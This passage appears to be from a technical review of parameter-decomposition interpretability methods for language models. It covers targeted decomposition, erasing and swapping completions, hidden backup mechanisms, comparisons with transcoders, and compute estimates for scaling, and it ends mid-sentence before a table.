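Two prompts of three tokens each leave a lot of room for merging. Both prompts begin with "import", and the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so each matrix receives only five different input vectors. Five rank-one pieces are enough to reproduce a matrix's outputs on five vectors, so 120 pieces are enough for all 24 matrices. The count of 77 is therefore little evidence of how many mechanisms the model uses to complete the prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey recommend choosing target data that is varied enough to separate the mechanisms of interest but activates as few irrelevant ones as possible.

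### A submodel for CSS

A larger experiment on the same model targeted all its mechanisms for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Vigouroux and Sharkey took the CSS files from the model's training data and removed the comments, so that tPD would not pick up mechanisms for plain English. tPD used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents, of which about 90 were active at a typical token position. The KL divergence under adversarial masks averaged 0.45. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that this is at least as accurate as the full decomposition, although the full decomposition had to cover every kind of text.

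They then ran a model made of only these subcomponents on text in several programming languages and in English. Its KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on everything else. On English it tended to predict "the" over and over, and on Python it predicted "count".

A divergence of 0.6 is not especially small. If the original model gives one of two tokens a probability of 90%, an altered model with a divergence of 0.6 might give that token 38%, and one with a divergence of 2 might give it 8%. The CSS-only model is a rough copy of one of the original's abilities, but even a rough copy could matter to a developer who wants to keep the weights private.

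The CSS-only model was also partly trained to be accurate on CSS. In this run, Vigouroux and Sharkey added a loss computed with the Δ-components removed and every subcomponent kept whole, which is how the CSS-only model works. They found this loss useful because unused subcomponents otherwise interfered with the output. The CSS-only model's failure on other languages shows that much of what the original model uses for them had gone into the Δ-components.

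Removing the original model's CSS ability is harder than extracting it, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also active on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore shortlisted subcomponents that are often active on CSS but rarely on general text, and inspected them by hand. Of the three they show, one helps to predict a hyphen after a keyword, and another helps to predict units such as "px" after a number. The third, in the last layer's MLP, is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it seems to depend on more than the spaces. Removing any one of them made the model worse at CSS and left its predictions for other languages almost unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey did not try to remove the whole ability.

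### Erasing and swapping two completions

The largest model in the paper is about the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 85 million weights, not counting those that convert between tokens and vectors. When the two import prompts were the target, tPD found 248 subcomponents.

Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the subcomponents one at a time. Some removals affected only the numpy prompt, some only the pandas prompt, and some both. To measure side effects, they ran each altered model on more than 100,000 tokens of general text and took the 99th percentile of the KL divergence, a value that only the worst 1% of tokens exceed. Some of the subcomponents used on both prompts, including ones active at the beginning of every line, also mattered for other text.

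The subcomponents that affected only one prompt were much more specific. Removing the numpy group eliminated the completion "np", and removing the pandas group eliminated "pd". On other text, the divergence from the original model stayed below 0.01. Vigouroux and Sharkey also ran the ordinary method on the two prompts alone. Its subcomponents reproduced the right completions, but removing them had large side effects on general text, as the example with $a$ suggests.

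A second edit swapped the two completions. The researchers chose two pairs of subcomponents in the same layer, one pair in the attention module's value matrix and one in the MLP's output matrix. Each pair had one subcomponent specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. They swapped the write vectors within each pair but left the read vectors unchanged, so the subcomponent that responds to numpy now writes what was previously written for pandas, and vice versa.

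The write vectors also need rescaling. Suppose the numpy read vector gives 2 on the numpy prompt and the pandas read vector gives 4 on the pandas prompt. The pandas write vector is then normally multiplied by 4. After the swap it would be multiplied by only 2, so it has to be doubled, and the numpy write vector has to be halved.

The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. On most tokens of general text, the divergence was below 0.1. The model also kept predicting "np" and "pd" correctly in unrelated contexts. Swapping is a stronger test than removal because training never optimises for it. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs.

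They acknowledge that short, memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit and that knowledge about the world will probably be harder. They compared the edits only with the ordinary method, so the results don't show whether tPD is better than fine-tuning or established editing techniques. tPD is also not the only way to make a narrow edit with parameter decomposition. A LessWrong post, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, describes destroying a 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German by adjusting a single number, the scale of one subcomponent related to German.

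Other evidence gives reason for caution about larger models. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models with VPD, removed the subcomponents that most affected chosen activation features, and measured how much those features changed relative to others. They divided the result by the same measure for randomly chosen subcomponents, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. When they targeted one feature at a time, VPD scored 0.9 on GPT-2 small, 0.5 on Google's Gemma-2-2B and 0.9 on Qwen-3-8B, while their own method scored 3.1, 2.7 and 6.7. They didn't test tPD, whose edits could be more precise because its second data stream is meant to limit side effects.

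### Hidden backups

A network sometimes has two mechanisms that do the same job. Suppose each adds 10 to the score of the right token, and the only other token has a score of 0. The right token's probability is almost exactly 100% with both mechanisms and 99.995% with either one alone. The penalty on causal importances then favours marking one of them as unimportant. In tPD, the mechanism marked unimportant can disappear into the Δ-component, where the researcher won't see it. Someone who wanted to erase a fact might remove the visible mechanism and leave a working backup in the model.

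Full decompositions have the same unsolved problem, but Vigouroux and Sharkey think it may be worse in tPD. Their rough test removes a subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a reduced model that contains only the active subcomponents. If the full model has a backup, the removal should do little damage there and more in the reduced model. They flagged a subcomponent if its removal raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

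To check the test, they built a small network with a known backup mechanism. The network reads a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign and has to repeat the number. During training, they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, which forced each layer to learn the whole task. The test flagged many of the network's attention subcomponents, so the decomposition had missed redundant mechanisms.

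The results for the language models were mixed. In the 12-layer model, the test found no sign of missing mechanisms for the two import prompts. The erasing experiment supports this result because the completions disappeared even though the Δ-components remained in place. In the CSS decomposition, the test flagged some subcomponents, which is preliminary evidence that the Δ-components contain backups.

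The test can detect only backups that compensate almost completely for the removed subcomponent. If removing a subcomponent badly disrupts the full model, the two divergences are no longer comparable. Many removals in the 12-layer model damaged the full model more than the reduced one, so the test applies to only a small fraction of the subcomponents.

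## Why the components must be fitted to the model's own weights

APD, SPD, VPD and tPD all work on the trained weights of the network they decompose. Someone who can only query a closed model might hope to avoid this by training a copy that gives the same answers and decomposing the copy instead. The argument against this shortcut has three premises:

1. A parameter decomposition is a division of one particular network's weights.
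2. Networks with different weights can give the same answers, so the parts of a copy may not be parts of the original.
3. Matching a model's answers does not identify its mechanisms, because made-up components can match them too.

Together, these imply that researchers have to fit the components to the original weights.

### What counts as a decomposition

The first of Vigouroux and Sharkey's four requirements is that the subcomponents sum to the original weights. The components of a network with other weights would not meet this requirement, so the first premise is true by definition.

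Bushnaq and colleagues give two practical reasons for working with a model's weights: to edit the model precisely and predictably, and to predict how it will behave on inputs unlike those researchers have studied. A researcher who only wants to know which topics the model's activations represent can use a sparse autoencoder instead.

They argue that a substitute with a different mathematical form makes both harder. A transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it replaces and often has different nonlinear functions, so it can perform computations the layer could not. Its designer has to guess what form the model's computation takes. Parameter components don't require this guess, because any combination of them is a set of weights the original architecture could have.

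### The same answers from different weights

If components sum to a network's weights, keeping all of them reproduces its behaviour. Braun and colleagues point out that components can reproduce the behaviour without summing to those weights, since different weights may produce the same behaviour.

For example, suppose the small layer with rows $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ only ever receives inputs $(a, b)$ without negative numbers. ReLU then changes nothing, and the output is $(3a + b) + (a + 3b) = 4a + 4b$. A copy with the matrix

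$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives the same output on all these inputs, but it does all the work in its first neuron. Someone who decomposed the copy would conclude that the second neuron is useless. Removing that neuron from the original would change its output for $(1, 0)$ from 4 to 3. The copy also fails on unfamiliar inputs. For $(1, -1)$ it outputs 0, while the original outputs 2.

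Large models probably have many such alternatives. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the shape of parameter space affects learning. According to this theory, many different settings of a large model's weights can reach the lowest possible loss on the training data.

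More queries would rule out some copies, and the input $(1, -1)$ would show that this one differs from the original. Other differences never affect the outputs. For example, if the original's first row were $(6, 2)$ and the network halved that neuron's value before adding it, every output would stay the same. This difference is harmless because the neuron still does the same job. So a copy could in principle have the same mechanisms as the original, but nobody could confirm this from the outputs alone. An outsider who recovered the exact weights from queries would then have access to the weights.

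### A lookup table that gives every right answer

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case to show why matching outputs isn't enough. For every training input $x$, invent a low-rank component $\theta_x$ that gives the right answer by itself:

$$f(x \mid \theta_x) = f(x \mid \theta)$$

Give this component an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on every other input. Then add one more component,

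$$\theta_{\text{rest}} = \theta - \sum_x \theta_x$$

with an importance of 0 on every input. As with the specialist networks that APD had to exclude, the sum is exact and one component is always enough. But the result is only a lookup table, which gives no guidance on new inputs. Inventing the entries takes nothing but the model's answers, and the weights come in only when the last component makes up the difference.

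The small layer outputs 2 for $(1, -1)$ and 4 for $(1, 0)$. A lookup table for these two inputs could be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the first matrix handles $(1, -1)$, the second handles $(1, 0)$, and the third is the remainder. Each of the first two gives the right output on its own input.

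Ablating the unimportant components in different combinations shows the problem. On $(1, -1)$, where the output should be 2, keeping the first two matrices gives 6, and keeping the first and third gives 0.

This test also ties the components to the original model. The remainder is whatever the invented components leave out of the original weights, so testing any combination that includes it requires those weights. Someone could drop the remainder and test only the invented components against one another, but if they passed, their sum would just be another copy, a new network with its own weights.

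VPD's training only partly enforces this test, since longer adversarial searches still find masks that break the decomposition. Some evidence suggests that the losses constrain the inside of the model as well as its outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues did not train their decomposition to match hidden activations, but its error on them under random masks was 0.41, compared with 0.33 for a version that was trained to do so.

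### What one training step requires

On the four-layer language model, each VPD training step used 64 texts of 512 tokens and involved four operations:

1. Read the matrices. VPD subtracts the subcomponents from each of the 24 matrices to get the Δ-components, which it needs for the penalty on their size and for the masked runs. Before the main training begins, VPD also spends 400 steps fitting the subcomponents to the matrices without using any text.
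2. Record the input to every matrix. These inputs contain 27,648 numbers per token, from which the causal-importance network computes 38,912 importances.
3. Run the model with masked matrices. Every token position has its own masks, so a single pass over the batch can use up to 32,768 different versions of each matrix.
4. Send gradients back from the output. They pass through the model's later layers to the write vectors, the read vectors, the causal-importance network and the adversarial masks.

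The table compares these operations with those of other methods, including activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher overwrites an activation, for example with zero or its value on another input, to see how the output changes.

| Method | Weights | Activations | Forward passes | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | Reads every matrix it decomposes | Input to each of those matrices | With matrices masked separately at each token | From the output to $U$, $V$, the importance network and the masks |
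| Sparse autoencoder | None | One vector per token, from one place | Ordinary | None through the model |
| Transcoder, usual training | None | Inputs and outputs of the MLP | Ordinary | None through the model |
| Transcoder trained on the final output | None | Inputs of the MLPs | With MLP outputs replaced | From the output to the replaced values |
| Activation patching | None | Values from another run, if the patch uses them | With chosen activations overwritten | None |
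| Hosted fine-tuning | The developer changes them but doesn't show them | None shown | Ordinary | From the error to the weights, on the developer's machines |

An outsider could fit a sparse autoencoder or an ordinary transcoder from a file of recorded activations. Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder for their one-layer model on about 1.6 billion samples, each pairing the vector that enters the MLP with the vector that comes out. VPD can't work from such a file. Its masks change at every step, and changing one matrix alters the activations in all later layers, so VPD has to run the model again each time.

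Hosted fine-tuning computes gradients for the weights, but the client receives only the changed model's answers and so cannot use those gradients to update $U$ and $V$. VPD's requirements are all operations on the weights, which leaves open whether the person who wants the decomposition must hold a copy of the weights or could have the developer run the operations.

### Gradients instead of weights

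Chrisman and colleagues introduced local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which fits directions in parameter space to gradients instead of to the weights. They call these directions subnetworks. Changing the weights along any one of them should affect the outputs for only some inputs.

For each input, L3D picks another input at random and takes the model's output on it as a reference. It measures the difference between the two outputs and computes the gradient of this difference for every weight it is decomposing. One learned matrix, $V^{\text{in}}$, turns the gradient into a short list of numbers, one per subnetwork. L3D keeps the largest 10% of these numbers across the batch, and a second learned matrix, $V^{\text{out}}$, tries to rebuild the gradient from them. Training minimises the relative error

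$$\frac{\| \nabla_W D - V^{\text{out}} \Lambda V^{\text{in}} \nabla_W D \|}{\| \nabla_W D \|}$$

where $\nabla_W D$ is the gradient and $\Lambda$ sets the discarded numbers to zero.

In the small layer, the output for $(1, -1)$ is 2. If the reference output is 1, the gradient of the squared difference with respect to the weights has rows $(2, -2)$ and $(0, 0)$. If the reference is 4, the rows are $(-4, 4)$ and $(0, 0)$. One subnetwork can rebuild both gradients because they lie along the same line in parameter space. That subnetwork shows which change to the weights would alter the output, but not which part of the current weights produces it. L3D gives every subnetwork a length of one and an arbitrary sign, so the subnetworks don't add up to the original weights.

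Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on toy networks. In the five-feature superposition model, it found five subnetworks that were almost parallel to the right directions, with a reconstruction error of 19%. They then trained a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs to multiply its input by a random matrix. L3D found one subnetwork per input, with an error of 6.4%. The coefficients they derived from the subnetworks closely matched the true ones ($r^2$ = 0.92).

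A deeper network that squared each of five inputs was harder to decompose, with an error of 32%. The paper attributes much of this error to the choice of how many subnetworks to keep, which allowed fewer than one per input on average. Moving the weights along one subnetwork still mainly changed the corresponding output.

One paper decomposed a single attention block of a small language model, trained on children's stories, into 100 subnetworks. The error was 40%, but many of the subnetworks seemed to have recognisable functions. One mattered most after "Thank", where the model predicts "you", and another after phrases such as "Lily and", where it predicts a second name. The paper describes these results as mainly qualitative and the ten examples in its main text as cherry-picked.

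An outsider with access to weight gradients could therefore search for mechanisms in parameter space without reading the weights. But L3D doesn't meet the requirement that the components sum to the weights, and it never tests what happens when several components are missing. It also relies on gradients to predict the effects of large changes. Chrisman and colleagues found this worked reasonably well in their experiments but are unsure whether it works for all circuits. Relying on gradients was also a weakness of APD's attributions when a softmax was saturated.

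### Large weights that do harm

Having the weights isn't enough to identify mechanisms either. Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights by calculating its virtual weights, which measure the direct effect of one unit on another. The simplest kind connects an input token to a possible next token. It is the dot product of the vector the input token writes into the residual stream and the vector the model uses to score the next token. Because the model has 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions, many of these vectors overlap, and two unrelated tokens can have a large virtual weight between them.

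In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict the final "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight worsens any prediction it affects.

Turner and colleagues used two measures to separate such interference from useful connections. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises on average when they remove a virtual weight, so harmful weights have negative values. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

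$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x \big[ \text{Var}_p(a) \big]$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and the variance weights each token by its predicted probability $p$. If a virtual weight adds 1 to the score of a single token, its effectiveness is 0.125 when that token has a probability of 50%, but only about 0.00005, or 2,500 times smaller, when the probability is 0.01%. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it raises the score of a token that other parts of the model have made very unlikely.

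Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes, so size was a poor guide to function. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the effectiveness range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

The rewritten model had about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of weights in the original. In a random sample, 47.6% were helpful on average, so even a perfect filter would probably leave tens of millions to interpret. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of units would need fewer connections.

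They also expect similar interference between the components that APD and VPD find, because those components pass information through the same residual stream. Interaction strengths calculated from the components' weights can therefore mislead researchers unless they also check which interactions matter on real text. VPD's masked forward passes provide a similar check of which components matter.

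### Transcoders trained for the same goal

The main objection to fitting the weights is that methods with less access may work just as well. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same four-layer model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the model's cross-entropy loss rose.

The first comparison used transcoders trained in the usual way to predict the activations at each layer. VPD increased the loss less than these transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This was true whether the number was measured as the active parts per module, the parts needed to rebuild each MLP's output, or the total parameters in the active parts.

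This comparison favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output and the transcoders did not. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the KL divergence at the output. Each transcoder can receive either the modified model's activations, including errors from earlier transcoders, or the original model's activations. A third option is to replace only one layer at a time. The table gives the increases in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD when it keeps every subcomponent with an importance above 0.

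| Method | Tested as in training | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | As low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 with original activations |
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four in place |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests | The same |

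An increase of 0.4 reduces the typical probability of the right next token by about a third, and an increase of 3 reduces it by 95%.

VPD's lead disappears once the transcoders have the same objective. For example, transcoders with 16 active latents per layer reached 0.23 when they received the original activations, while VPD reached 0.42. These transcoders need edited activations and gradients, but not the weights. This is a good reason not to fit components to the weights for someone who only wants a sparse model that reproduces the outputs in one fixed setting.

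Bushnaq and colleagues conclude from the large errors in the other settings that transcoders trained with earlier errors learn to compensate for them, in addition to approximating the MLPs. This is a milder version of the lookup table's problem, which is that it produces the right outputs through a different computation from the model's.

However, VPD's stability may not come entirely from the weights. Its training masks random selections of matrices by random amounts, so it already covers situations like those in all three tests. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each transcoder in only one setting, so their experiment doesn't rule out that training in a mixture of settings would make a transcoder more stable too.

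### Interpretability and feature splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues measured interpretability with intruder detection. A language model receives several texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. With five texts, guessing is right 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way and better than those trained on the final output, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They justify this cut-off by noting that it hardly changes the decomposed model's performance.

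VPD has a clearer advantage in avoiding feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available latents from about 4,000 to 32,000, the transcoders used almost all of them, whereas the number of subcomponents VPD used hardly depended on how many it started with.

They also looked for individual latents that had split. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of the active latents had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. A match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output vectors. The VPD figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because even between VPD runs of the same size, the best-matching write vectors fell just short of that threshold on average, so many subcomponents probably had no match at all. The constant number of active subcomponents is better evidence against splitting.

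### Components fitted to recorded activations

The strongest challenge comes from activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), the method of Cao and colleagues. It represents a weight matrix by rank-one components, as VPD does, but fits them to the matrix's recorded inputs and outputs. For an input $x$, the rebuilt output is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\, u_c (v_c \cdot x)$$

where $u_c$ and $v_c$ are the write and read vectors, and $g_c$ is either 1 or 0. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream decides which components are on, so each component corresponds to one activation feature. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt output and the autoencoder's own error. It doesn't look at the model's final output, so no gradients have to pass through the later layers.

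ASPD also doesn't require its components to sum to the weights or to survive ablation in different combinations. Cao and colleagues tested losses for these two requirements on other methods and left them out of ASPD because the effects were mixed or negative. They count transcoders as parameter decomposition, since each transcoder latent reads along one direction, switches on or off, and writes along another.

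They ran an intruder test on one matrix from each of three models, with the following accuracies:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with ASPD's output-rebuilding loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

On the two larger models, VPD scored close to the 0.20 expected from guessing, and ignoring small importances didn't change this. On Gemma, its components also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. In the editing test where VPD did no better than random edits, the transcoders scored 3.0, 4.3 and 2.5 times the random baseline on the three models. So the transcoders, which learned only from recorded activations, made more precise edits than VPD.

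These results conflict with VPD's good scores on the four-layer model. Cao and colleagues think the final output is a poor training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model, because the signal has to pass through all the later layers. VPD may also have needed more tuning, since Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several settings, including the learning rates and the weight on minimality, usually need extensive adjustment on a new model. Either way, meeting VPD's requirements doesn't guarantee useful components on larger models.

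ASPD can also describe interactions across a whole model. Cao and colleagues fitted 442,368 components to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, then studied how the model completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". Earlier research had identified attention heads that help the model avoid repeating "Tom". Removing one pair of query and key components from the weights largely suppressed one such head's attention pattern.

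ASPD's success weakens the claim that useful components must sum to the original weights, but it doesn't provide a division of those weights. Suppose one component is active only when the small layer receives $(1, -1)$ and another only when it receives $(1, 0)$. These two components rebuild both of the matrix's outputs exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

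Their sum has the rows $(4, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, which isn't the layer's matrix. With one component for every input, the decomposition would be a lookup table for a single matrix. In practice, ASPD has far fewer components than training tokens, so it has to reuse components. But its losses don't test what the unused components would do.

ASPD requires more access than it seems to, because the recordings needed to fit it to a weight matrix are enough to reconstruct the matrix, apart from rounding errors and directions that the data never uses. The matrix is linear, so anyone who records enough of its inputs and outputs can solve for its entries. The small layer turns $(1, 0)$ into $(3, 1)$, which is the first column of its matrix. It turns $(1, -1)$ into $(2, -2)$, and subtracting this from $(3, 1)$ gives the second column, $(1, 3)$. A matrix with 768 inputs needs only 768 independent recordings,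 while Cao and colleagues trained on two billion tokens. The recordings used to train an ordinary MLP transcoder don't expose the weights so directly, because they come from either side of a nonlinear function.

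## Compute and memory from toy models to frontier models

Decomposing a small language model with VPD took several times as much computation as training it. The compute and memory figures below are estimates from published settings, unless credited to a paper. Everything about frontier models is extrapolation, because the largest language model that researchers have fully decomposed has only 67 million weights.

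### Storing the components

An APD component has one number for every weight in the network. VPD split 28.3 million of the language model's weights, so 10,000 APD components for the same weights would contain 283 billion numbers. At four bytes each, they would take up 1.1 terabytes. Training would take roughly four times as much memory, because it also stores a gradient for each number and the two running averages that Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps.

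Each subcomponent stores only a write vector and a read vector. Together, the two vectors contain 3,840 numbers for a subcomponent of the model's 768-by-3,072 MLP matrices and 1,536 for a subcomponent of its attention matrices. Ten thousand subcomponents therefore contain at most about 38 million numbers.

Storage also grows more slowly with subcomponents than with APD's components. Braun and colleagues warned that APD's memory use could in the worst case grow with the square of the network's size. If the number of components rises in proportion to the number of weights, doubling the weights doubles both the number of components and the length of each, so storage quadruples. Doubling both sides of a matrix quadruples its weights. If the number of subcomponents doubles too, their storage also quadruples, because each is twice as long, so it grows in proportion to the number of weights.

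The subcomponents turn out to be a small part of what VPD has to hold in memory:

| Item | Numbers | Estimated memory during training |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 APD components | 283 billion | 4.5 TB |
| 10,000 subcomponents | At most 38 million | 0.6 GB |
| VPD's 38,912 initial subcomponents | 121 million | 1.9 GB |
| VPD's causal-importance network | 539 million | 8.6 GB |
| VPD's adversarial sources | 1.28 billion | 20 GB |

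The causal-importance network has 19 times as many weights as the matrices it helps decompose. The sources, which set the adversarial masks, take up even more memory because VPD keeps one for every subcomponent and Δ-component at each of the 32,768 token positions in a batch. These figures are based on four-byte numbers and exclude the activations needed for a backward pass. Even so, the run could fit on a single large GPU or a few smaller ones, while APD would have needed dozens just to hold its components.

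### One backward pass for every possible token

APD would also have been far too slow, because its attributions take one backward pass per output. The toy models had between 5 and 100 outputs, but the language model has 50,277, one for each possible next token.

A backward pass through this model takes about 280 million arithmetic operations per token of text. Repeating it for every output would take 14 trillion operations per token, about 1,900 times as many as VPD's whole training step. Over the text that VPD used, these backward passes alone would take more than 8,000 times as much computation as training the model. APD would then have to multiply each gradient by each component.

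Braun and colleagues suggested that random combinations of outputs might replace the separate backward pass for each output with a single pass. An attribution depends on a sum of squares, one for each output. For example, if removing a component would change two outputs by 3 and 1, the sum of squares is 10. If each output is given a random plus or minus sign, one backward pass from their total gives a squared result of 16 when the signs agree and 4 when they differ, which averages to 10. A single draw is noisy, but many training steps could average out the noise. The change would not have solved the memory problem, which Bushnaq and colleagues listed first among their reasons for replacing APD. SPD and VPD avoid per-output gradients because they run backward from a single number, the loss.

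### What the VPD run cost

Vigouroux and Sharkey give rules for counting the operations in a decomposition run. Each weight in a matrix costs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A matrix made of $C$ subcomponents costs

$$2C(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$$

operations per token, where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the lengths of its input and output. A backward pass costs twice as much as a forward pass. The rules also count attention and the output layer, which turns the final vector into token scores, but ignore smaller operations such as the softmax.

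For example, the first matrix in each MLP takes 4.7 million operations in the original model. VPD split it into 3,072 subcomponents, so the decomposed version takes 23.6 million, five times as many.

Applying these rules to the settings that Bushnaq and colleagues published gives the following estimates:

| Part of a training step | Passes | Operations per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 forward | 140 million | 2% |
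| Causal-importance network | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3,334 million | 45% |
| Model with random masks | 1 forward, 1 backward | 977 million | 13% |
| Model with adversarial masks | 3 forward, 3 backward | 2,932 million | 40% |
| Total | | 7,383 million | 100% |

There are three adversarial passes because VPD updates the sources twice before it computes the loss, and a third time with the loss itself.

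The run had 400,000 steps, each using 64 texts of 512 tokens, for a total of 13.1 billion tokens. This required about $9.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which would take 11 days on a GPU that sustained $10^{14}$ operations per second.

Training the original model took 100,000 steps of 1,024 texts, or 52.4 billion tokens. At 420 million operations per token, that is $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The decomposition therefore took about 4.4 times as much computation as pretraining, using a quarter of the tokens but almost 18 times as much computation per token. The published rules leave out applying the Δ-components. Including this step would raise the ratio to about 4.8.

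Activation-based methods needed much less compute on the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their comparison transcoders on 500 million tokens. A set of ordinary transcoders for all four MLPs would have taken between 0.1% and 0.7% of the VPD run's compute, depending on the number of latents. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because transcoders don't cover attention. Still, it doesn't support Braun and colleagues' early suspicion that a reasonably efficient successor to APD would compare well on compute with sparse dictionary methods, the family that includes autoencoders and transcoders. Their argument was about the compute needed to reverse engineer a whole network, including the connections between latents, which nobody has yet done with either approach.

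### Why a targeted run is cheaper

With the settings that Vigouroux and Sharkey published, the CSS decomposition takes 5% to 8% as many operations as the full VPD run, depending on how many passes tPD's second stream of data needs. This agrees with their own figure of about 7%.

Most of the saving comes from these differences:

| Setting | Full VPD run | CSS run |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 400,000 | 50,000 |
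| Tokens, counting both data streams | 13.1 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Initial subcomponents | 38,912 | 6,584 |
| Numbers in the subcomponents | 121 million | 19 million |
| Weights in the causal-importance network | 539 million | 52 million |

The CSS run processed a quarter as many tokens and used roughly a quarter as much compute on each, so it used about 7% as much compute in total. Compute per token did not fall further because every pass through the decomposed model still ends in the full output layer. In the CSS run, that layer accounted for almost two thirds of the compute in each pass.

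Targeting a single programming language still took about 30% as much computation as training the model, or 7% of the full run. Narrower targets need much less. The run on the 12-layer model with two import prompts used texts of 3 and 64 tokens, a small causal-importance network and 30,000 steps. It probably needed less than 0.5% of the computation of the full four-layer run, although the 12-layer model had three times as many weights to decompose.

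Vigouroux and Sharkey also suggest using targeted runs to prepare for full ones. Researchers could try out settings quickly and learn facts about the model that a full decomposition should reproduce.

### The largest models decomposed so far

How large a model researchers have decomposed depends on how much of it they had to explain:

| Work | Model | What the decomposition covers |
|---|---|---|
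| Christensen and Smith, November 2025 | GPT-2 small | Parts of the model, on two sentences |
| Bushnaq and colleagues, April 2026 | 4 layers, 67 million weights | All attention and MLP matrices, on general text |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026 | 12 layers, 85 million weights without embeddings | All attention and MLP matrices, on two prompts |
| Cao and colleagues, September 2026 | GPT-2 small | All attention and MLP matrices, on general text, but the components need not sum to the weights |
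| Cao and colleagues, September 2026 | Qwen-3-8B | One attention matrix, on general text |

Only the four-layer model has a published decomposition that covers general text, includes every attention and MLP matrix, and adds up to the original weights. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues still described VPD as limited to a model of that size, and no larger full decomposition appears to have been published by early December. The appendix to their paper gives settings for a causal-importance network covering all of GPT-2 small, but the VPD scores in their main results all come from single matrices.

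Cao and colleagues' own method, ASPD, scales more easily. They trained its components for GPT-2 small on four GPUs. These components contain about a billion numbers, 12 for each weight they describe. The training would have taken about a sixth of the computation of the VPD run, while covering three times as many weights, because ASPD doesn't run backward through the whole model or search for adversarial masks.

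In their announcement, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers who developed VPD called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" to models people care about. But in the VPD paper, they wrote that the methods will probably need further improvement as larger models reveal new problems. Two months later, Vigouroux and Sharkey wrote that frontier models would require scaling up by several more orders of magnitude, with no known right answer to guide the engineering. A model with a trillion weights has about 35,000 times as many as VPD has decomposed.

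### Scenarios for a trillion weights

Goodfire has already run an activation-based method at this scale. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and used them to train a sparse autoencoder. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that speed, collecting one layer's activations for three billion tokens takes about 60 hours, or six hours on ten such machines. The compressed activations filled 33 terabytes.

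We can use this speed to roughly convert operations into GPU time. For example, a hypothetical model might have a trillion weights in 60 layers and use 30 billion of those weights on each token. Models like this have mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only a few. Pretraining this model on 15 trillion tokens would take about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If its forward passes ran as fast as Goodfire's, that would take about 800 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one GPU running for a year).

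All the figures in this table are extrapolations:

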